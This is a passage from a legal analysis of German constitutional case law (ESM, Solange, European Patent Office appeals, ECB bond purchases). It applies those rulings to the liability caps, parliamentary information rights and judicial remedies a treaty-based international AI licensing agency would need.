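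The Bundestag and Bundesrat approved the treaty by two-thirds majorities in June 2012. Several groups of complainants, one with more than 11,000 people, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the President from signing it. On 12 September, the court's Second Senate refused in *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012), but it allowed ratification only on two conditions, one of which concerned the size of Germany's financial obligations.

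Article 8 of the treaty limited each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its share of the capital. But under Article 25, if one member failed to pay when the fund called for money, the fund would send all the members a "revised increased" call to cover the shortfall. This raised the question of whether Germany could owe more than its 190 billion euro share. The court thought the limit probably applied to increased calls too, since it would otherwise serve no purpose. It also saw how someone could argue the opposite, because the fund needed cash quickly in a crisis and Germany could be said to be only advancing the excess, which it would have a claim to recover.

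Because the cap was only probable, the judges required Germany to ensure under international law that no provision could raise its obligations above its share without its representative's consent. Germany also had to declare that it would not be bound by the treaty if this reservation proved ineffective. On 27 September, fifteen days after the ruling, all the ESM's members issued a joint declaration confirming the cap, and Germany issued its own in the same words, so nobody had to renegotiate the treaty. But for an AI treaty with dozens of parties, it would be safer to write the cap into the text, because a single government could hold up German ratification by refusing to sign such a declaration.

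Another objection was that the treaty gave members no express right to leave. The court found this omission acceptable because, under the cap, Germany's liability could not grow without a new decision by the Bundestag.

### Germany's veto and the duty to pay on time

On 18 March 2014, the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the remaining complaints in its final judgment, *2 BvR 1390/12* (2014). The joint declaration had already settled the question of the cap, and the more interesting part of the judgment concerns voting.

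The Bundestag controls the fund through Germany's representative. On the most important decisions, such as granting a loan, the representative must vote no unless the full Bundestag has agreed. This works only because Germany can block those decisions. They require unanimity or, in an emergency, 85 per cent of the votes, and Germany has about 27 per cent. That is also enough to block most other decisions, which require 80 per cent. If admitting new members would reduce Germany's share too far, the government could agree only if the voting rules were changed.

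Germany would also lose its veto if it paid late, because the treaty suspends all the votes of a member in default. The court therefore required the Bundestag to arrange the budget so that Germany could always pay in full and on time, even if it thought a demand was wrong and had to contest it afterwards. A supplementary budget might take longer than the seven days allowed for payment, so parliament has to set money aside as soon as it can foresee a call. In 2014 parliament expected no calls beyond the capital to be paid in, and the court accepted that forecast.

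A worldwide AI agency could not easily copy this arrangement. Germany might contribute 5 or 10 per cent of the agency's money, and if votes were proportional to contributions, it could not block a decision that needed an 80 per cent majority. Germany would need a veto or an opt-out, as it would for changes to the licensing rules, and an opt-out seems more realistic in a body with many members.

Some of the complainants also demanded a two-thirds majority for especially large commitments, such as an increase in the fund's capital. The court replied that the required majority does not depend on the amount, and that an increase would neither amend the Basic Law nor change its content by transferring sovereign powers. The cost of an AI treaty therefore does not affect the majority it needs.

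### Borrowing for the pandemic

The next big dispute arose when the member states authorised the European Commission to borrow up to 750 billion euros (in 2018 prices) for recovery from the Covid-19 pandemic. DW's *Top court rules Germany can participate in EU COVID fund* reports that the plaintiffs feared Germany might have to pay if other states did not meet their obligations, which could burden it for decades. In April 2021 the court refused to stop ratification, and on 6 December 2022 it rejected the complaints by six votes to one.

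The majority did not think the programme made Germany liable for other states' decisions in the way the court had ruled out in 2011. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 6 December 2022* (2022) relies on limits to the amount, duration and purpose of the borrowing. The judges also found that the EU had not manifestly exceeded its powers, a test used mainly in the cases on the European Central Bank.

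Justice Peter Müller dissented. He seriously doubted that the EU treaties allowed this kind of borrowing, and he thought the court should at least have asked the EU's Court of Justice before ruling. In *Federal Constitutional Court allows Corona Recovery Fund*, Lucke (2022), the main complainant, preferred the dissent.

Commentators disagree about how much the majority allowed. Dermine and Bobić, in *Of Winners and Losers*, emphasise the conditions, which they say prevent the programme from becoming a "transfer union" in which some states permanently pay for others. Nguyen and van den Brink (2022), in *The Bundesverfassungsgericht's NextGenerationEU Ruling*, also do not read the decision as freely permitting a permanent EU fund. *Acquitted on the benefit of doubt but not proven innocent* finds the reasoning too ambiguous to establish whether the EU could use the model again outside a pandemic.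 For an AI agency, the safer assumption is that the court would accept a single loan for a defined project but would examine a standing power to borrow much more closely.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) also constrains the federal budget, although it does not concern an international body. Ruling on an application by 197 members of the Bundestag, the court voided a supplementary budget that moved 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund. After that decision, a German government could hardly use borrowing authority left over from an earlier emergency to pay an unexpected bill from an AI agency.

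### What the Bundestag has to know

The other condition of September 2012 concerned secrecy. The ESM treaty made the fund's archives and documents inviolable, bound its staff to professional secrecy and gave them immunity for their official acts. It made no general exception for national parliaments, so on a strict reading the Bundestag could have had to vote on billions of euros without seeing the documents that explained why the fund needed the money.

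The court thought these rules were meant to keep information from outsiders such as traders, not from the parliaments responsible for the money. But other members might read them differently, so Germany also had to secure its reading under international law, which it did through the joint declaration.

Three months earlier, in the Greens' case over the rescue fund, the court had ruled that the government itself must keep the Bundestag informed. The ruling also covered the Euro Plus Pact, an agreement to coordinate economic policy. Fox News' *German court backs lawmakers input on euro crisis* reports that the court's president, Andreas Voßkuhle, took seriously the argument that involving parliament can be counterproductive, but said that "democracy has its price."

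The Federal Constitutional Court recognised a limit to this duty in *2 BvE 4/11* (2012). It held that ministers have a core area in which they may deliberate confidentially, and that parliament has no right to information until the government has formed its own opinion. This exception ends once ministers are ready to take a German position into talks with other governments.

The strict duty to inform the Bundestag "comprehensively and at the earliest possible time" comes from Article 23, so it would not automatically cover a worldwide AI agency under Article 24. But in the ESM case the court also held that the principle of democracy gives the Bundestag a basic right to the information it needs to judge the reasons for a decision and its consequences. That right should apply whenever an international body asks the Bundestag for money.

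An AI agency would hold secrets at least as sensitive as the ESM's, including test results that describe how to misuse a model, and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies would not want hundreds of politicians to see them, but the Bundestag rarely needs such details. If the agency asked for 200 million euros to improve security after a break-in, members would need to know what had gone wrong and why the sum was reasonable, but would not need a copy of the stolen model.

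Some information would still be too sensitive for an open session. The government cannot send all such matters to a handful of members, because in February 2012 the court largely upheld a challenge to a law that gave a small special committee many of the Bundestag's powers over the temporary rescue fund. The later ESM statute uses such a committee only for certain bond purchases, and only if even the fact that members are discussing them must stay secret. An AI treaty could let national parliaments see classified reports under agreed security rules, and the Bundestag could use a small committee only in the few cases where a leak would defeat the purpose of the decision.

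### Three bills from an AI agency

Suppose Germany pays 10 per cent of the example agency's costs. The treaty could commit it to very different kinds of expense:

| Obligation | Germany's cost | Cap | Fresh vote in the Bundestag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a yearly budget of €400 million | €40 million a year | A limit on increases is enough | Only to exceed that limit |
| Share of €30 billion in damages after a leak | €3 billion, or more if others default | Essential | Before Germany pays more than the cap |
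| Share of five computing centres at €8 billion each | €4 billion | Essential | For each centre that the treaty does not specify |

The yearly contribution raises no serious problem. The Bundestag knows the amount when it approves the treaty, and it includes the contribution in each year's budget. Other members might later outvote Germany and raise the contribution, but even double the amount would be tiny in a federal budget of more than 500 billion euros. Capping the rate of increase would remove any remaining doubt.

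Damages are the most dangerous of the three, although they may never arise. If an inspector leaked a company's most valuable model, nobody could know in advance how much the company would claim. If members responsible for half of the costs then refused to pay, a rule like the ESM's increased call would double Germany's bill from 3 to 6 billion euros. The court prohibits incalculable burdens like this unless the Bundestag consents first, even though an inspector's mistake is not exactly another state's free decision. The treaty should therefore state a maximum for Germany that includes other members' unpaid shares. It could also say that members are not liable for the agency's debts, as the ESM treaty does, and require the agency to buy insurance. That would protect Germany only if the agency could not recover the money by raising contributions.

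How the Bundestag must approve the computing centres depends on who decides to build them. If the treaty names five centres and fixes the maximum cost of each, the Bundestag approves them when it approves the treaty. If the agency's council can order more centres by majority vote, Germany needs a limit on its total contribution and a right to stay out of each project until the Bundestag has approved it. The court developed the rule requiring separate votes in cases about aid to other states, and a shared centre is different because Germany would get computing time in return. The court might therefore accept a single approval for several centres, but a vote on each would be an easy precaution.

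Version A of the example agency would need only a defined contribution and access to information for the Bundestag. Versions B and C would also need a firm cap on damages, because inspectors could leak secrets and a wrongly refused licence could cost a company billions. Any version that built computing centres would need a limit on their cost.

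## Protecting rights and providing legal remedies: from Solange to the European Patent Office

A cap on damages protects German taxpayers if an AI agency makes an expensive mistake, but it does not help the company harmed by the mistake. If a German authority wrongly refuses a company a licence, the company can sue in an administrative court. But international organisations are normally immune from national courts, so a treaty has to provide some other remedy. Since 1974 the Federal Constitutional Court has been working out how good that remedy must be. Its three leading cases on European law all began with an import or export licence, which makes them more relevant to an AI agency than their subjects suggest.

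### The bargain of 1974 and 1986

Lawyers call two of the court's orders *Solange I* and *Solange II*, after the German word for "as long as". Together, the orders meant that the German judges would stop checking European rules against German basic rights once European institutions protected such rights well enough themselves.

The first case, *Solange I*, began in August 1967, when a Frankfurt trading company obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal by the end of the year. It had to pay a deposit, which it would lose if it exported less. In October the Finance Ministry reimposed a levy that made exporting more expensive, and the company shipped only about 11,500 tonnes. A German agency, applying European farm rules, kept DM 17,026.47 of the deposit. *Solange I in the Mirror of Time* (Lang, 2025) recounts how the Frankfurt Administrative Court first asked the European Court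 of Justice whether the rules were valid. The European court said they were, but the Frankfurt court did not accept this and put the same question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), five of the eight judges agreed to examine European Community rules as long as the Community lacked a catalogue of basic rights that was adopted by a parliament and matched the one in the Basic Law. The court could not declare a European rule invalid, but it could forbid German authorities to apply it. All eight judges found that the deposit violated no basic right.

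The three dissenters thought the court should not have examined the rules. In their view, the Luxembourg court already protected rights through its case law, and it made no difference whether those rights were written in a list. They also warned that if every country tested European rules against its own constitution, some rules would apply in some countries but not in others.

The second case began in July 1976, when a company applied for a licence to import 1,000 tons of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. The German authority refused because the European Commission had restricted such imports. The Commission lifted the restriction at the end of the year and the company got its licence, but it continued its lawsuit because it feared further refusals. The Federal Constitutional Court unanimously ruled against the company in its *Order of 22 October 1986* (1986).

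By then the court considered European protection essentially equivalent to Germany's. The European Court of Justice had recognised rights including property, occupational freedom, equal treatment and the right to be heard. The European institutions had jointly promised in 1977 to respect basic rights, and every member state had joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Community still had no binding catalogue of rights, but the German court now accepted the joint declaration and the Convention instead. It reversed its earlier formula and said it would no longer review European legislation against German basic rights as long as the Community generally guaranteed effective protection. This condition is known as equivalent protection. The court had only suspended its review and could resume it if European protection declined.

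Lawyers still disagree about whether the German court's 1974 threat worked. Supporters say it pushed the Luxembourg court to take rights seriously. Critics reply that the Luxembourg court had begun to do so in 1969, and that the judgment the German court later called the most important step came fifteen days before the 1974 order. Lang thinks European farm policy posed no real danger to basic rights, but he finds the Luxembourg court's examination of the deposit superficial. He concludes that the conflict between the courts probably helped. That seems a fair reading, since the 1977 promise and most of the case law that the German judges praised in 1986 came after 1974.

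### Bananas and the burden of proof

In 1996, the Frankfurt Administrative Court again referred a case to the Federal Constitutional Court. Three years earlier, the Community had introduced import licences and quotas for bananas to protect growers in Europe and in certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Nineteen companies of the Atlanta group, which had been importing 410,000 tonnes a year from elsewhere, complained that their quotas were too small. The European Court of Justice upheld the rules, but the Frankfurt judges referred the case because they believed the Maastricht judgment had revived full German review of Community law.

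The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000) corrected that reading and rejected the referral as inadmissible. To be heard, a court or complainant must show in detail that European protection of the right in question has generally fallen below the standard of 1986, by comparing German and European protection as the judges had done that year. The Frankfurt court had not done this, nor had it addressed a newer Luxembourg judgment that required the Commission to help importers through the transition.

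To challenge an EU rule in this way, a company therefore has to write something close to a survey of European rights law and conclude that the system is failing, which hardly anyone can do. An AI agency could not count on the same deference at first. By 1986 the Luxembourg court had years of decisions to support that deference, whereas a new agency's tribunal would have none, so German judges would have to rely mainly on the text of the treaty.

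### An unanswered complaint about school fees

In 2018 the court applied these ideas to an organisation under Article 24, the European Schools. The schools mainly teach the children of EU staff, but also admit other pupils for a fee. In 2003 some fees rose by more than 30 per cent. Several parents in Frankfurt went to the schools' own Complaints Board, which declared it had no jurisdiction. They then sued in Germany, where the highest civil court held that German courts had no jurisdiction either.

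The parents lost again at the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's *Effective protection of fundamental rights must be guaranteed* (2018) explains that they had not addressed a rule that appeared to give the Complaints Board jurisdiction after all, or shown that the board's refusal was more than a single mistake. So neither the board nor Germany's highest civil court ever ruled on whether the increase was excessive.

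The decision is still useful to treaty drafters. The court confirmed that Germany may completely exclude the jurisdiction of its own courts, as the court had already accepted for Eurocontrol's charges. In return, the organisation must offer effective legal protection through an independent body that actually exercises its jurisdiction. German authorities must work to secure this protection throughout the organisation's existence, not only when Germany joins.

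### The Patent Office complaints

The European Patent Office is the closest precedent for an AI licensing body. It belongs to an international organisation outside the EU, examines technical applications, and grants patents that have the effect of national ones. Its Boards of Appeal review its decisions. After losing all or part of their patents before these boards, companies lodged five constitutional complaints, the first in October 2010. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022) found all five inadmissible.

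The complaints by the Australian, Swiss, American and British companies failed immediately, because only domestic companies can invoke the substantive basic rights. Companies based elsewhere in the EU count as domestic if they have a sufficient link to Germany, but the British company lost this status through Brexit while its case was pending. The test is where a company has its actual headquarters or main activity, regardless of its owners' nationality. An American AI developer therefore could not bring such a complaint in Karlsruhe, but its German subsidiary probably could if it ran a real business in Germany and had applied for the licence itself.

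The remaining companies had complained directly against decisions of the Patent Office. Smaller panels of the court had once allowed such complaints, but the full Senate now ruled them out, as it had already done for EU institutions. A constitutional complaint must concern German public authority, and the court cannot reverse the decision of an organisation that enjoys immunity. Nor could the companies rely on the constitutional rights to be heard and to have one's case decided by the lawful judge, because those rights bind only German courts. The judge in charge of the case had warned the companies in 2018 that the law might have changed, but they persisted.

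The complainants should have argued that the German government and the Bundestag had failed to ensure effective legal protection at the European Patent Office. The court can then review the organisation indirectly by examining the act of approval, whether the organisation has since violated the minimum standard, and whether German authorities did enough about it. Decisions that fall below the standard are inapplicable in Germany, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office's system of appeal inadmissible* (2023).

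### When the act of approval itself becomes unconstitutional

The government and the Bundestag must monitor the organisation continuously. If they find that protection has fallen below the minimum, they must try to restore it, if necessary by having the treaty amended. In the meantime they must limit the effect of the unlawful decisions in Germany as far as they can. They have wide discretion over how to do this, and violate their duty only if they do nothing or if their measures are obviously unsuitable or fall far short of what is needed.

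A single wrong decision by an international body does not make parliament's act approving the treaty unconstitutional. The act becomes unconstitutional only if bad practice results from a structural defect in the rules that parliament approved. If an AI agency's tribunal misreads a company's safety report in one case, the company suffers an injustice, but the act remains constitutional. If the treaty lets the agency's director dismiss judges at will, and the judges always side with the director, the defect is in the treaty and the act could be unconstitutional.

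An act can also become unconstitutional because circumstances change. Since the member states signed the patent convention in 1973, the European courts have become much stricter about separating judges from administrators. The German court reads its minimum standard in light of those courts' case law, so a tribunal that met the standard when a treaty began may no longer meet it thirty years later.

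### The checklist of remedies

The minimum standard goes back to a short list in the order of 1986. Together, the later decisions require the following:

- A person whose rights the organisation may have violated can have the decision reviewed on both facts and law. The organisation may not make this practically impossible or unreasonably difficult without good reason.
- The reviewing body is independent. It is separate from the administration it reviews, and its members take no instructions and cannot lose their posts for an unwelcome ruling.
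- It has enough power to decide the dispute, and it uses that power.
- It hears the parties before deciding and does not surprise them with grounds they could not have expected.
- The parties have suitable means of attack and defence, including a chance to present evidence and answer the other side's.
- They can freely choose a competent lawyer.
- The body can impose effective sanctions when it finds a violation.

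The court weighs the points on this list together, so a system can pass despite a weakness on one of them. As with Eurocontrol, the court does not expect a copy of the German system. One level of review is enough, and judges may serve fixed and even renewable terms. German constitutional law does not require reasons for a final decision that no one can appeal, but the European courts do, so a treaty should provide for written reasons.

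The list also sets no fixed deadline, requiring only that proceedings end within a reasonable time, which depends on the case. The Patent Office's boards are supposed to issue a decision within three months of the hearing but may set a later date, and the court did not object to this.

### The appeal boards before and after 2016

Until July 2016, the Boards of Appeal were a department of the European Patent Office, the body whose decisions they reviewed. One of the Office's vice-presidents headed the department and had to follow the president's instructions. By custom, the same person also chaired the Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles points of law and reviews serious procedural errors by the other boards.

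The president had further influence over the boards' members. They served five-year terms, which are short for an international tribunal. The member states' Administrative Council appointed them, but only on the president's proposal, and it had to consult the president before deciding on a second term. The president could also propose disciplinary measures. The members were formally independent, and the convention barred anyone from instructing them, but those who wanted a second term had an obvious reason not to displease the president.

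The reform turned the boards into a separate unit under their own president, who answers only to the Administrative Council. The Patent Office's president handed over most powers over the boards' staff, including the power to propose appointments and disciplinary action. The office's president still helps to propose the boards' president, but now does so with a new committee, half of whose members are serving or former judges.

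The Federal Constitutional Court said that there were "some arguments" that the old arrangement had fallen below the minimum, but that the reform had largely fixed the defects. The Administrative Council had created the separate unit by changing the convention's implementing rules. The office's president had then transferred the powers over staff in a decision that reserved the right to take them back in exceptional circumstances. The court held that taking them back would violate the new rules. The boards' published notice, the EPO's *Decision of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, mentions the court's praise for the reform but omits its doubts about the years before.

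Those doubts did not help companies that had lost their patents before the reform. The court asked whether German authorities had to act at the time of its ruling, and by 2022 the problem had mostly gone. The monitoring duty can improve a tribunal for future applicants, but it may not help the company that complains. The founders of an AI agency should therefore separate its tribunal from its administration in the founding treaty.

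### Two tests from Strasbourg

A company can also turn to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention to Germany and the other members of the Council of Europe. In *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), two programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt through an outside firm. They claimed that German law made them employees of the agency, but the agency invoked its immunity and the German courts dismissed their case. The Strasbourg court accepted the dismissal. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and they could have gone to the agency's independent Appeals Board or sued the firm that had hired them out.

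The second test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005). In 1993 the Irish authorities seized a Boeing 737 during a maintenance stop, under a European sanctions regulation against Yugoslavia. As Schorkopf recounts, the Turkish airline Bosphorus had leased the aircraft from Yugoslav Airlines. Bosphorus lost about three years of its four-year lease, but the court found no violation of its property rights.

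The Strasbourg court reasoned much as the German court had in 1986, and even used the words "as long as". If an organisation protects rights in a way comparable to the Convention, the court presumes that a member state acts lawfully when it merely carries out its obligations to the organisation. A complainant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". If the state had a choice, the presumption does not apply and the state is fully responsible.

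The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is more open to complaints than Germany's Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. Complainants do not have to prove a general decline in the protection of fundamental rights, and companies from outside the EU can complain too. But the Strasbourg court can hold only states responsible, and an AI agency would not be a party to the Convention. If German police closed a data centre on the agency's orders, the operator could bring a case against Germany. That would be harder if the agency had refused a licence and no German authority had acted.

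### A company without a licence

Suppose the example agency refuses to let a company in Munich train a model because it thinks the model could help someone plan a mass-casualty attack. The treaty should let the company appeal to a tribunal that can examine both the law and the technical evidence. The Patent Office's technical boards, which combine lawyers and engineers, are a useful precedent. No tribunal member should have worked on the application, and the agency's director should have no say in whether members serve a second term. If the company wins, the tribunal must be able to cancel the refusal and order a new decision by a fixed date.

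Speed matters more here than in most of the decided cases. The mushroom importer got its final ruling ten years after it applied. A planned model may be obsolete within one year, so winning after a long case would help very little. The treaty should provide an accelerated procedure, perhaps with a decision within two months, and compensation for a wrongful refusal.

A refused AI licence also has harsher consequences than a refused European patent. National patents remain available under the patent convention, so an inventor can apply for a German one instead, whereas a developer without a licence is not allowed to train the model at all. The German court has not said that the minimum standard rises with the severity of the decision, but a tribunal with obvious weaknesses would be harder to defend when it reviews licence refusals.

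If the tribunal upheld the refusal, the company could not ask a German court to overturn it. It could complain to the Federal Constitutional Court that the government and the Bundestag had tolerated a structural defect, but it would need evidence about how the tribunal worked in general.

### Inspectors at the door

A search creates a different difficulty because a court cannot undo it. Once inspectors have copied a model's weights, a judgment in the company's favour does not erase the copy. The Basic Law protects business premises as well as homes, and German authorities normally need a judge's order to search them. The patent cases did not concern searches, so it remains open how much of this protection an international body must provide to meet the minimum standard.

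The safest solution is for a German judge to approve a search before the inspectors enter, except in an emergency. The Banking Union rules already rely on national courts in this way. If the treaty instead has the agency's own tribunal approve searches, one of its members should be available at short notice. The company should also be able to have disputed material sealed until the tribunal rules on it, and to have unlawfully copied data deleted.

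Routine, announced inspections are less intrusive and may not need an order each time. But the company should still be able to challenge their scope, for example if inspectors who came to count chips start reading research notes.

Immunity could also leave injured parties without a legal remedy if an inspector damages equipment or leaks a secret. The European Space Agency's convention obliges its council to waive immunity where relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. An AI treaty could copy this rule and provide for arbitration where the council refuses a waiver.

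### Evidence the company may not see

An AI agency will sometimes rely on information that it cannot safely publish. An intelligence service might report that foreign agents have got into a company's network, or a test might reveal a new way to make a pathogen. If the agency refuses a licence because of such information and does not disclose it, the company can appeal but will not know what to argue.

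The Federal Constitutional Court did not consider classified evidence in the patent cases, but its account of a fair hearing suggests some limits on using such evidence. Relying on Strasbourg case law, the court said that a fair hearing includes a right to inspect the files and a real chance to comment on the evidence. The chance to comment is particularly important if the evidence is technical, the judges do not know the field and the evidence is likely to decide the case. A dispute about an AI model could easily meet all three conditions.

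The company probably does not have to see all the evidence. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that states may keep some security evidence secret, but required that the person affected at least learn the essence of the grounds. An AI treaty could likewise let the tribunal see the full file and decide for itself whether secrecy was necessary. The company would get a summary precise enough to answer, which might include the date of the suspected break-in and the system involved, but not the informant's name.

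Some countries also use security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for a party without telling it what they have read. This would help, but the checklist includes a lawyer of the company's own choice, so the cleared lawyer should work alongside that lawyer, not replace them. If even a summary would reveal too much, the agency should have to prove its case with other evidence. An unexplained refusal based entirely on secret material would be very hard to reconcile with the minimum standard.

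Version A of the example agency makes no binding decisions, so a simple procedure for correcting false findings should be enough. If Version B's inspectors can enter on their own authority, it needs a judge who can stop or limit a search before they copy anything. Version C would meet the standard with a fast, independent tribunal that covers every item on the checklist and tells a company at least the essence of the case against it.

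## Staying within the mandate after ratification: the bond-purchase rulings

If a tribunal upholds a rule that the agency had no power to make, the company that challenged it has had its remedy in a fair hearing, but Germany is subject to a power that the Bundestag never transferred. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore claims the right to check whether an international body has stayed within its mandate. It announced this check, called ultra vires review, in its Maastricht judgment of 1993. It has found an EU act in breach only once, on 5 May 2020, when it ruled on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds, which began in 2015.

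The central bank is a fairly good analogy for an AI agency because its experts take no instructions, its field is technical, and few outsiders can judge whether a particular measure was necessary.

### Complaints about German inaction

Voters who think the central bank has exceeded its powers must bring their complaint against the German government and the Bundestag, as the patent companies should have done. They argue under Article 38 that both neglected their responsibility for integration by not acting when an EU institution clearly went beyond the integration agenda. Parliamentary groups can make the same argument in a dispute between state organs, and a company can contest a German judgment or official order that rests on the disputed EU act.

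If the court finds a breach, the government and the Bundestag can try to give the EU the power it lacked by amending the EU treaties and passing the necessary German statute. Otherwise they must work to have the act withdrawn and limit its effects in Germany, as they must when an organisation's legal protection fails. German authorities and courts may not apply the act or help carry it out.

### The Honeywell conditions

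The court set strict conditions for ultra vires review in its Honeywell order of 6 July 2010. A German statute had let employers hire anyone aged 52 or over on a fixed-term contract without giving a reason. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice held in Mangold that this discriminated against older workers, so German labour courts stopped applying the rule, and Honeywell, a car-parts supplier, lost a case to one of its workers. It complained that the Court of Justice had invented a ban on age discrimination that the EU treaties did not contain.

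The complaint failed. The German judges held that they could find an EU act ultra vires only if:

- the EU body has manifestly exceeded its powers;
- the breach shifts power from the member states to the EU in a structurally significant way;
- the Court of Justice has first had a chance to interpret the treaties and rule on the act.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) explains these terms further. A breach can be manifest even if some scholars defend the act and showing the error takes careful reasoning. A shift of power is generally structurally significant if the EU would have needed a treaty amendment to act lawfully. The German judges must also allow the Court of Justice a margin of error, accepting an interpretation they think is wrong as long as it follows recognised legal methods and is not arbitrary.

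In Honeywell, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not have to decide whether the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The EU already had powers to combat age discrimination, so any excess was too small to shift the balance between the EU and its members. Justice Landau dissented because he thought the new conditions made the court's review too weak. It was hard to imagine a case that would meet them all.

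### The threat of 2014 and the retreat of 2016

In the summer of 2012, investors were demanding such high interest from some euro countries that people feared the currency might break up. In September the European Central Bank announced that it would buy the bonds of countries in trouble, without a fixed limit, if they accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. Interest rates fell on the announcement alone. Several groups of complainants, again including Peter Gauweiler, argued that the bank was exceeding its mandate by rescuing governments.

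On 14 January 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice for the first time. It said that the European Central Bank's bond-purchase programme probably exceeded the bank's mandate, unless the Court of Justice read the programme much more narrowly. Two of the eight judges dissented. One of them, Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, warned that a court trying to secure the rule of law can overstep its own powers.

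The Court of Justice upheld the programme in June 2015 but set limits. For example, the bank could not announce particular purchases in advance, and it had to wait some time after a government issued a bond before buying it. On 21 June 2016, the German court dismissed the complaints but made the limits conditions for the participation of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and so got part of what it had wanted.

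The judges still had considerable concerns that the Court of Justice had accepted the central bank's description of its own aims without checking the facts behind it. They said that a body with wide discretion can in effect decide how far its powers reach if judges hardly check how it uses that discretion. They did not act on this objection in 2016, when the bank had not yet bought any bonds under the programme.

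### More than two trillion euros

By then the European Central Bank was buying bonds on a huge scale under a different programme. In early 2015, when inflation in the euro area was far below the bank's target of just under 2 per cent, the bank and the national central banks began buying government bonds and similar securities from banks and other investors. They could not buy directly from governments, because the EU treaties forbid central banks to finance states. The purchases were meant to raise inflation by lowering interest rates, so that households and firms would borrow and spend more.

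The wider programme, which also covered private securities, started with purchases of 60 billion euros a month and rose to 80 billion in 2016. The bank stopped adding to its holdings at the end of 2018 but resumed in November 2019. By then it and the national banks had bought public-sector bonds worth about 2,088 billion euros. One of the complaints against the programme came from 1,734 people.

Their main legal argument concerned the boundary between monetary and economic policy. The EU alone is responsible for monetary policy in the euro area, while economic policy remains mostly with the member states. Purchases on this scale affect both, because they make it cheaper for governments to borrow. In July 2017 the German court asked the Court of Justice whether the programme had gone beyond monetary policy.

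In its Weiss judgment of December 2018, the Court of Justice held that the European Central Bank had not exceeded its mandate, because it was pursuing an inflation target with an instrument that the treaties allowed. Any monetary measure affects the wider economy, and the bank could hardly do its work if it had to avoid every foreseeable effect. The measure also had to be proportionate, but the judges checked this only for manifest errors. They found none, since other central banks had used such purchases successfully, lower interest rates alone would not have been enough, and the bank had limited the risk of losses.

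### An answer the German judges would not accept

The German judges, by seven votes to one, called this reasoning "simply not comprehensible". They needed a finding of this kind to avoid having to follow the Weiss judgment, because the Court of Justice is allowed a margin of error unless its interpretation is arbitrary.

The German judges criticized how the Court of Justice had tested proportionality. A measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, if no milder measure would do, and if its benefits outweigh the harm it causes. The Court of Justice had examined the first two points, but on the third it had considered little beyond possible losses on the bonds. The German judges thought this made the test useless for separating monetary from economic policy, because the bank could name a monetary aim, choose an instrument from its list and then do almost anything to the economy.

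The German judges added that the Court of Justice took practical effects seriously almost everywhere else. For instance, if a member state restricts imports to protect health, it asks for evidence that the restriction works and that a milder one would not. The judges saw no reason to ask less of an independent central bank. They said the bank's independence covers how it uses its powers but not how far those powers extend.

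The German judges therefore held that this part of the Weiss judgment was ultra vires and did not bind them, so they had to examine the bond programme themselves.

### What the central bank had not weighed

The Federal Constitutional Court did not find that the bond purchases were disproportionate. It found that nobody could tell, because the bank's decisions contained no balancing of the monetary aim against the economic effects. The judges listed some of the effects they had in mind:

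- Governments could borrow cheaply and might put off reforms.
- Commercial banks could pass risky bonds to the central banks.
- Savers and private pension schemes earned less.
- House prices rose, especially in large cities.
- Companies that were no longer viable survived on cheap credit.

The bank was free to decide how much weight to give each of these, but it could not ignore them. The judges also expected the bank to justify the programme more rigorously as it continued, because the side effects would grow with the programme's size and length.

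The complainants also argued, unsuccessfully, that the programme was a disguised way of financing governments. The court had serious doubts about the programme on this point too, but it found no manifest breach because of two of the programme's rules. The central banks could buy no more than a third of any one government bond issue, and they divided their purchases among countries by each country's share in the European Central Bank's capital, not by financial need.

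The judgment came during the first wave of Covid-19. The court had planned to announce it on 24 March but postponed it because of the pandemic (Thiele 2020, *VB vom Blatt*). European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* notes that the judges expressly excluded the new pandemic measures from their ruling. Three days after the judgment, the Court of Justice replied that it alone could decide whether an EU institution had broken EU law. Politicians in Poland, whose government had its own dispute with that court, welcomed the German ruling.

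### Three months to find better reasons

The German court could not give orders to the European Central Bank (ECB), so it gave them to German institutions. The government and the Bundestag had to press the ECB to assess whether its programme was proportionate. The Bundesbank had to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision with comprehensible reasons. It would also have had to plan the sale of the bonds it already held. The Bundesbank made about a quarter of the purchases, so its withdrawal would have seriously weakened the programme.

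The Bundesbank did not have to stop taking part in the purchases. In early June 2020 the ECB's Governing Council concluded that their benefits had clearly outweighed their costs and decided to continue them. On 24 June it allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. The finance minister sent them to the Bundestag two days later, with a letter saying that the ECB had met the court's requirements. Members could read them in the Bundestag's secure reading room from that weekend, and the ECB soon declassified several of them.

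On 2 July the Bundestag resolved that the bank's assessment was sufficient. The governing parties, the Greens and the liberal FDP voted in favour, the AfD voted against and the Left abstained. Four members from the FDP and the CDU/CSU filed separate statements complaining, among other things, that some documents were still secret, that all were in English and that the reasons were too thin.

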